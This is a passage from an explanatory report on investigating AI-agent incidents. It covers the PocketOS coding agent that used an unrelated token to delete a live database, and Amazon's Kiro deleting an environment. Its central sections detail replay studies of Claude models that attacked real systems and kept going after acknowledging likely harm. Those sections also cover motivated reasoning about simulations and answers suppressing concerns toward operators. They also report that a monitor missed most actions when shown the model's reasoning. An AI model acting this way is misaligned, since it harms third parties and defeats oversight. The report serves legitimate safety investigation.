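A more widely quoted confession came from an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the reply.

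| What the agent wrote | Where else an investigator could look | What the sentence adds |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran a destructive action without being asked" | The instructions and the delete request | Nothing |
| "I violated every principle I was given" | The project's rules, compared with the command | Nothing reliable |
| "I guessed instead of verifying" | The transcript, for any check before the command | A place to look |
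| "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" | The recorded reasoning, if the software kept it | An untested claim |

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent was therefore right to say it had broken its rules, but anyone who read the instructions and the command could have reached the same conclusion.

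The most useful facts about the cause came from people. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, published the delete request and explained that Railway's system had accepted it because the token was valid. In a post that Readwise reproduces, Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and had not known that it could also delete live data. He also pointed out that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but that a request sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same delay.

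None of this appears in the lines Live Science quotes. A narrower token or a delay on deletions would have limited the damage whatever the agent understood, but a reader who had only those lines might conclude that PocketOS needed a more careful agent. According to Fortune, Replit's fixes were also mostly changes to the agent's surroundings, including automatically separating test and live databases. Crane said the story was not about one bad agent.

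An investigator can easily check whether a confession adds anything to the transcript by adapting the test for privileged access. The investigator can give the same transcript, without the confession, to a model from another developer and ask it the same neutral question. If that model also writes that the agent guessed and failed to verify, the confession has probably added nothing. If only the agent mentions a particular file or a mistaken belief about what the token could do, the investigator has a lead to check against the recorded reasoning and the provider's logs.

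## Testing a model's account by replaying the incident

An agent's explanation usually implies that it would have acted differently under other conditions. If the accountancy firm's agent deleted the client's uploads because it thought the folder held only drafts, it should leave the folder alone when it can see the uploads there. An investigator can test this with a replay experiment, which restarts the model from a point in the transcript, often with one thing changed, to see what it does next.

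### How a replay works

The investigator cuts the transcript just before the delete command and gives everything up to that point to the same version of the model, which generates the next step again. The model's output is partly random, so one replay is weak evidence. Suppose the agent deletes the folder without listing its contents in 30 of 40 replays. The investigator then adds a listing that shows the link to Uploads, changes nothing else, and runs another 40. If the agent now deletes the folder in only four, its ignorance of the link probably helped cause the loss. If it still deletes the folder in about 30, ignorance is a poor explanation, even if the recorded reasoning seems sincere.

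To replay more than one step, the investigator has to supply the outputs of the agent's tools. Running the real commands could repeat the harm, so another model usually writes plausible outputs instead. The investigator can also pause the transcript and insert a question, such as whether the folder contains anything the client needs. Each answer comes from a separate copy of the run, so the investigator can ask questions at 50 points without one question affecting the answers to the others.

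Investigators cannot return a pilot to the minute before a crash with no memory of what followed, change one instrument reading and watch what happens 40 times. A human witness who is questioned again remembers the first interview and knows how the incident ended. A model has no memory of the incident beyond the text it receives, so investigators can put the same version of it back in practically the same position by giving it the same text.

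### Four incidents and two diagnoses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) used replays to investigate the four incidents in which Claude, wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access, attacked real systems. In their reasoning, the models gave different accounts of what they were attacking.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | What its reasoning called the targets | How the run ended |
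|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package under a name that a document in the test told staff to install | Parts of a simulated internet | Time ran out as it prepared another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to get the flag from its assigned target, then found a real company with almost the same name | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
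| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically, so it searched nearby network addresses | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Parts of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

In July, before running any replays, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package. Among other things, the model tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account.

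Mythos 5's reasoning already gave grounds for doubt. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

In September, Anthropic said it should not have made "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". Its new diagnosis is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task.

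### Whether Mythos 5 believed in the simulation

Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the output as such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%.

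So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the run kept it from doing so. The gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the incident. The copies also had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a fair reason to expect a simulation at first, but it became a weaker one as the model encountered bot protection, payment processors and security scanners.

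Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Late in the run, the agent software replaced the long transcript with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the share rose to about 40%. Compaction changed only the text in front of the model, so its stated belief seems to have depended heavily on what it had recently written.

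The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic does not consider this effect large, but interprets it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. That is plausible, though calling a question private may also suggest that the questioner expects a confession.

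Some of the answers contradicted each other, and as Anthropic points out, at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report. When Mythos 5 acknowledged a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases the model changed its answer to say that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new information about the target.

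### Whether the belief affected its actions

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have deterred it. To test this, Anthropic replayed the run from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. Anthropic edited the outputs before each point to include signs that the system was real or fake, such as security certificate details.

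At action 67, the signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. In one replay, the model described the package index as real or "a very complete simulation" and added "proceeding regardless".

Anthropic also tried a blunter edit, adding one line to a tool output that identified the host as live on the public internet and not an emulated service or a replica. In replays with this line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

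These results are compatible if Mythos 5 would stop only when it was practically certain that a target was real. In that case, its talk of a simulation reflected actual doubt, because removing all doubt changed what it did. The false prompt and the misconfiguration therefore remain part of the cause, as Anthropic thought in July. But the model also went ahead after writing that the target might well be real, and a mistaken belief does not explain that.

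Another set of replays tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. The line about the public internet may have worked so well partly because it also came just before the decision.

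### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 gave a different account of its attack. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the test machine could reach it and its name matched. Its answers to follow-up questions gave the same account. Of these answers, 89% described the company as real and 75% described the model as having authorisation.

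Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately.

| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with scans, changes or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner from the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A forceful note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

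In the replays, more evidence that the company was real made practically no difference, but evidence that access was forbidden made a large difference. This supports the model's account of why it acted. It does not make the model's conduct reasonable, because the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the replays.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.7 who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system. The model conceded every time that it did not, but the question strongly suggested that answer. The effect of the banner is much better evidence that the model had been relying on its supposed permission.

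### A model that happened to stop

The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to reason about whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the target out of scope and stopped. In its July report, Anthropic treated this as encouraging because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop unprompted, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents were not enough to show a trend.

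When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when the company name was fictitious. Recognising the company therefore seems to have made the model more likely to back off, but was rarely enough to make it do so.

How likely the model is to stop during a long run, given a rate of 5.5%, depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If whatever kept it going at one point also kept it going at the next, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

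Anthropic also wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model stopped in every replay where Anthropic wrote that the environment was real, in none where it wrote that the environment was simulated, and in 14% where the text was neutral. Inserting any text may have had some effect, so 14% is a fairer baseline for this test than 5.5%.

The most practical finding came when Anthropic changed the instructions to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that began when its target went down, the model then gave up within four turns every time. An investigator who read only the original reasoning would probably have blamed the false belief in a replica, and might have missed that the model had no approved way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented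 it. Anthropic did not replay that incident.

Anthropic told the research model that it had accepted every sign of a simulation and explained away every sign of a real internet, then asked whether that was biased. All of its answers at least partly agreed, but this was another leading question. A comparison with separate copies of the model gives better evidence. The copies judged 66% of the same observations to be signs of a real internet, while the model's reasoning had labelled only 31% of them that way. The gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the comparison covered only the period when the model was actively considering whether the internet was real.

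### Readings of internal activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that the models' activations did not match their words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph of text meant to describe them. The template lens (T-lens) scores how closely an activation resembles the ones that typically come before a particular word.

In passages where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages. The NLA described something real at 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated. At one of these, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA described a real page from the payment company Stripe.

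Anthropic regards these readings as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. An NLA can produce false descriptions, and the T-lens gives only a score for each word. A more basic problem is that the checkout page was real, so the activations may have represented it accurately without containing any judgement about whether the model was in a simulation. To interpret the 44 cases, an investigator would need to know how often the NLA describes simulated things as real, a figure Anthropic does not give.

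The NLA also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". This signal was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. Anthropic notes a harmless explanation, that the model was writing an argument for its position and the NLA simply described the text. Anthropic also checked the research model and found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped. Ten cases are too few to show what the model knew.

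### Which evidence Anthropic trusts most

Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers the most. This is surprising, because relying on the chain of thought had led to the July diagnosis. Anthropic says researchers have the most experience interpreting these two sources, and it considers replays and activation readings more sensitive to technical choices and more open to interpretation.

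It is fair to be cautious about the newer methods because they are less familiar, but familiarity does not make the older ones accurate. Anthropic found that a model's answers to follow-up questions changed with the timing and wording of the question, and that reading the reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor's input included the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results.

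Anthropic's ranking makes more sense as a guide to where to begin. Opus 4.7's reasoning showed that it thought it had permission, and Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation. Without these leads, nobody would have known which edits to try. But replays are stronger evidence of whether a stated reason affected the action, because they don't require the model to be honest or to know its own motives. Anthropic comes close to this view elsewhere in the assessment, where it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions and gives replays as an example.

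### AISI's replays

UK AISI replayed its July incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer, and published the results on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The two organisations had shared and discussed their findings, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

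*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident. The investigators had the agent's software summarise the run just before Mythos 5 was due to submit the malicious code. They then replaced misleading wording in the summary, such as calling the people involved "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Finally, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of its tools, or asked it about the maintainer.

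With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, counting those in which it only made preparations. One of the clarifications was that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not reach the flag. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

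This may be consistent with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped the original plan, because the two tests intervened at different points. AISI placed its clarifications in a long summary that still listed the malicious code change among the next steps. By then the model had set up an account and posted a message designed to trick the maintainer or his AI tools into running its code. Anthropic placed its line immediately before a much earlier decision. If a model is more likely to continue with a plan once it has started acting on it, as Anthropic suspects, AISI's version should have been harder to stop.

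AISI found the same drift in the model's answers. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with 16 clarifications, and it increasingly said the maintainer was simulated. A Claude Opus 5 grader examined only the tool calls and results from these replays. It found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. New information therefore does not explain why the model grew more confident.

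When asked directly whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. The most common was that his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which the model took as a sign that he was an AI planted by the test's designers. Human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that he was simulated, and regard this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the wrong answer were likely to be worse. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same developer, which is stronger evidence.

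Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. This result depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The replays also help explain the refusal in the summary of Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute them to the model that writes the summaries. Because such refusals are so common, the one in the incident summary is weak evidence of what the agent was thinking at that moment.

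METR is due to investigate both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published findings on either. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR, but they relied solely on that report and did not investigate the incidents.

### Looking for the cause in training

A replay can show which features of a situation affected a model, but not how training made the model respond to them that way. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms occurred during training but did not become more common as training went on.

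Anthropic then did something like a replay of the training itself. It went back to a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. Some such exercises give the model an impossible task and reward it for accepting failure. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, the average score was about 5.2 for the partly trained version, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra exercises.

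Anthropic had left an early set of such exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. The experiment supports that judgement, but it used a broader set of exercises than the omitted set, so it cannot show how much leaving them out contributed to the incident.

### Limits of the method

Replays are an awkward way to test whether a model wrongly thinks it is in a simulation, because they are simulations themselves. If the simulator writes an unconvincing reply, a model that calls the environment fake is right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In 89% of runs in a separate AISI test with 100 invented scenarios, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

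The opposite error is also possible, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in AISI's replays, but it also showed more awareness that it might be facing such a test. The replays therefore cannot establish how much of its good behavior came from better values and how much from being better at detecting tests.

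A replay that starts midway also keeps everything the agent had already done, so some of the misconduct may come from the model continuing that pattern. Starting from scratch avoids this, but produces a new run that may never reach the same decision. The results also depend on the design of the simulation. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, while across AISI's 100 scenarios it tried to deliver malicious code 1% of the time. The two tests counted different actions, and Anthropic designed its test to provoke misconduct. It is safer to compare rates within one experiment than to rely on any single rate.

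AI graders add further uncertainty. Neither organisation could have people read every replay, so both used models to classify whether an answer admitted harm or an action counted as an attack. Anthropic read flagged outputs but could not check them all. AISI used Opus 5 to classify every model's replays, including Opus 5's own. A grader that makes the same mistakes in every condition will distort the rates but may leave the difference between conditions roughly intact. But if talk of a simulation affects its classifications, the difference could be distorted as well, because that talk varies with the edits.

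Finally, investigators need the model that acted. If its developer has withdrawn it or never released it, outsiders may have nothing to replay, and a newer model is a poor substitute. Anthropic had nine models each take a single turn from the decisive moment of the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time and Opus 5 every time. An investigator who had only Opus 5 would have concluded that the attack was very unlikely. But Opus 5 almost never declined to proceed from the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours, so investigators could not correct for the difference by assuming that the newer model is more cautious.

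## Statements by the companies and people who ran the agent

A replay could show that the accountancy firm's agent would have left the client's uploads alone if it had seen them in the folder, but not why the agent had permission to delete them. Somebody at the firm chose that setting, perhaps by copying another account's, and only the firm can explain the choice.

Developers and operators are often the only source for how an agent was set up, including its model version, system prompt, tools and permissions. They also know what they told staff about using it, and whether anyone had reported trouble before, as people at OpenAI had in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Much of this is recorded in settings files, support tickets and staff chat, but outsiders can only ask for a document if they know it exists. The reasons for a decision may never have been written down.

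### Four kinds of statement

A company's account of an incident usually mixes statements of fact, an assurance that its records are complete, a diagnosis of the cause and a judgement of how serious the harm was.

| Kind of statement | What the accountancy firm might say | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The agent's account could delete client uploads | Read the server's permission settings for that Monday, with their history of changes |
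| Attestation of completeness | These are all the logs from that day | Take events from a record the firm does not control and look for them in the logs it supplied |
| Diagnosis | The employee's instruction was too vague | Replay the run with a clearer instruction |
| Judgement of severity | The agent deleted only a few files | Ask the client what the files were for |

Factual statements are the easiest to check, as long as the company keeps old settings. Attestations are harder to check because they are claims that nothing is missing, and the company usually decides where to look. METR could test how complete OpenAI's transcripts were only because it had a separate copy of the agents' messages to sample from.

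A company can report the facts of an incident correctly and still misdiagnose the cause. Anthropic revised its diagnosis of Claude's intrusions within two months, although the events had not changed. The repairs a company makes are a rough check on its diagnosis. If the accountancy firm blames the employee's wording but takes away the agent's permission to delete uploads, that suggests it thinks the permission mattered too, though companies also change things out of caution.

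### Incentives and admissions

A company that describes its own failure may invite lawsuits, draw regulators' attention and lose sales. But a false statement is risky when somebody else has a copy of the evidence, and regulators and prosecutors may treat a company more leniently if it cooperates. These reasons to be open are weakest when the company has the only records.

An admission that harms the speaker deserves extra weight because people rarely invent one. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes the engineer Alexey Grigorev's account of how Claude Code erased his website's live systems, including years of course data. He admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes itself.

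Suppose companies admit fault in 40% of the incidents where they were at fault and in 1% of those where they were not. An investigator who starts with a 50% estimate that the company was at fault should raise it to about 98% after an admission, but lower it only to about 38% after a denial, because companies at fault often deny it too.

But an admission is good evidence only of what the speaker was in a position to know. Grigorev knew which checks he had skipped, but he had no special knowledge of why the agent acted as it did. A speaker may also admit to the less damaging of two faults. For example, a company that sells an AI tool may prefer to say that an employee misused it than that the tool is defective.

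A company's first statement is often wrong for an innocent reason: it has to tell customers and reporters something before its engineers have finished reading the logs. Investigators can learn more from whether the company corrects the statement once it knows better than from the original error.

### Cruise's October 2023 crash

Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the crash, Cruise had to explain what an autonomous system had done, and it held most of the evidence. This put it in the same position as the operator of an AI agent that has caused harm, although a taxi is not an AI model working through software tools. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated Cruise's conduct for both companies, and Cruise filed the resulting report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

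At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Early news reports blamed the taxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement had left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan but ended before the dragging, and its executives began correcting the story. According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who wrote Cruise's press statement did not know about the dragging when the company posted it at 12:53 a.m.

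At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer who had studied the taxi's data posted in a chat channel with 77 people in it that the taxi had moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people discussed this at a 6:00 a.m. meeting, and at 6:45 senior leaders discussed it and decided not to amend the press statement. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", though senior members of the communications team knew this was false.

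Cruise gave some audiences a fuller account than it gave others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Cruise's driverless permit.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | Whether it mentioned the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, October 3 | A video that stopped around the moment of impact | No |
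| Mayor's office, October 3 | The full 45-second video, over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA meeting, October 3, 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which kept freezing or going blank | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments, October 3 | The full video, without interruption | Yes, according to Cruise staff |
| DMV, October 3 | A video, though nobody could establish which one | No |
| NHTSA, October 3, 1:40 p.m. | A file of the full video | Only in the footage |
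| NHTSA, first written report, October 3, 2:37 p.m. | A description of the crash | No |
| NHTSA, second written report, October 10 | The same description, with "no updates" | No |
| NHTSA, third written report | A fuller description, after GM intervened | Yes |

Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that they had meant to show NHTSA the video without describing it and then answer questions. NHTSA's officials had not seen the taxi's second movement, so they could hardly ask about it. Cruise's notes from preparing for the meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that this movement was the "biggest issue candidly".

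The paralegal who drafted the first written report did not know that the pedestrian had been dragged. He sent the draft to three colleagues for approval, including the deputy general counsel, and nobody discussed adding the dragging, although NHTSA's instructions asked for details from before, during and after the crash. For the second report, he asked colleagues for news about the incident and the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. The second report therefore attested that there were "no updates", though nobody had properly checked.

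NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video file. On October 5, a Forbes reporter told Cruise that a San Francisco politician had described the dragging to him. Cruise did not comment. The Forbes article of October 6 appears to be the first public report of it. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive its regulators is harder to settle. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to deceive. That November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

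Both conclusions should be discounted somewhat. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, and that some witnesses were unavailable after Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. Cruise made its admission as part of a deal that let it avoid a trial. The conclusions also concern partly different acts, since Quinn Emanuel concentrated on the October 3 briefings and the criminal charge concerned Cruise's written report.

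The messages and notes that Quinn Emanuel collected are better evidence than either conclusion. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and its report quotes many messages that embarrass its own clients. A commissioned inquiry can bring out valuable records even if its verdict on its client deserves caution. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video an hour before it filed the first report, which would be strange if it planned to hide the dragging from the agency. There is a much stronger case that Cruise misled the public, because its leaders discussed correcting the press statement and chose not to, which Smith calls a lie by omission.

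Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the taxi had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. This agreed with Cruise's internal analysis. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Cruise heavily redacted the published version of Exponent's report, including, Smith notes, the number of cameras on the car.

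NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reporting (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and sharing some privileged documents. Cruise's chief executive and its heads of product and communications had left by January 2024, and nine others left in December 2023. The lost permit probably cost the company far more than the $2 million in fines.

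### Amazon and "user error"

Cruise left out a fact. The two sides in the dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, agree on most of the facts but disagree about the cause.

According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, AWS engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions.

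In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the system. It explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro chose it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but replies that an AI agent made this one.

A replay could help separate the two causes. If Kiro usually deletes the environment when given this task, and experienced engineers with the same permissions almost never do, then the tool was part of the cause and "user error" is an incomplete explanation. If deletion was a standard repair that happened to go wrong, Amazon's diagnosis is more plausible. An investigator would also want to know whether the engineer saw the plan before Kiro carried it out. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

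Both Amazon and the employees who spoke about the outages have interests that could affect their accounts. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells AI coding tools to its cloud customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, some of whom doubted the tools that Amazon was pressing them to use. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

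Amazon's statements about a second outage show that a company can dispute part of a report without denying that the incident happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that both outages were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the Financial Times may have attributed the outage to the wrong division.

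Amazon called the December outage "extremely limited" and said that no customers had inquired about it. The description seems fair, since a senior AWS employee quoted by the Financial Times also called the outages small. But customers who could not see their spending for 13 hours might have been inconvenienced without writing to Amazon.

A similar argument followed several outages of Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. That person may have been concealing something or correcting a mistake in a draft. The document's editing history would show who removed the words, but probably only that person could say why.

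Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same post, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That advice is plainly related to AI, even if the engineer should perhaps have checked it and, as Amazon says, its systems let the error spread further than it should have. Amazon's description of what happened is therefore more useful than its claim about the cause.

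### The person at the controls

"User error" is Amazon's statement about one of its own employees. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times attributes any account to the engineer who was using Kiro in December. That engineer might have said what other employees told the Financial Times, that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. Whoever set that policy had more influence over the risk than the engineer did.

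The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what the system did.

The most closely documented example is the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The car was driving itself, with one employee (the safety driver) in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the safety driver, the software and the company.

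The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, so it waited a second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The driver then had about 0.2 seconds to respond.

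Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo, the car's manufacturer, told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Only the companies could have supplied these reasons. But Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving after the crash, so the obstacles were evidently not permanent. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

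The driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. But a camera in the car showed her placing a phone in the centre console before the drive, phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and the tablet's log contains no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Like companies, people at the controls have reasons to protect themselves, so investigators need to check their statements just as carefully.

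The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars and rarely reviewed the video of drivers available to it. It had never reprimanded this driver and had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

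Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He argues that dozens of uneventful trips along the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that calling this "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind. This is a strong point about prevention, because a replacement driver would have faced the same monotonous task. It also shows how much it matters which factor an investigator labels the cause. The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, but many readers will interpret "probable cause" as blame.

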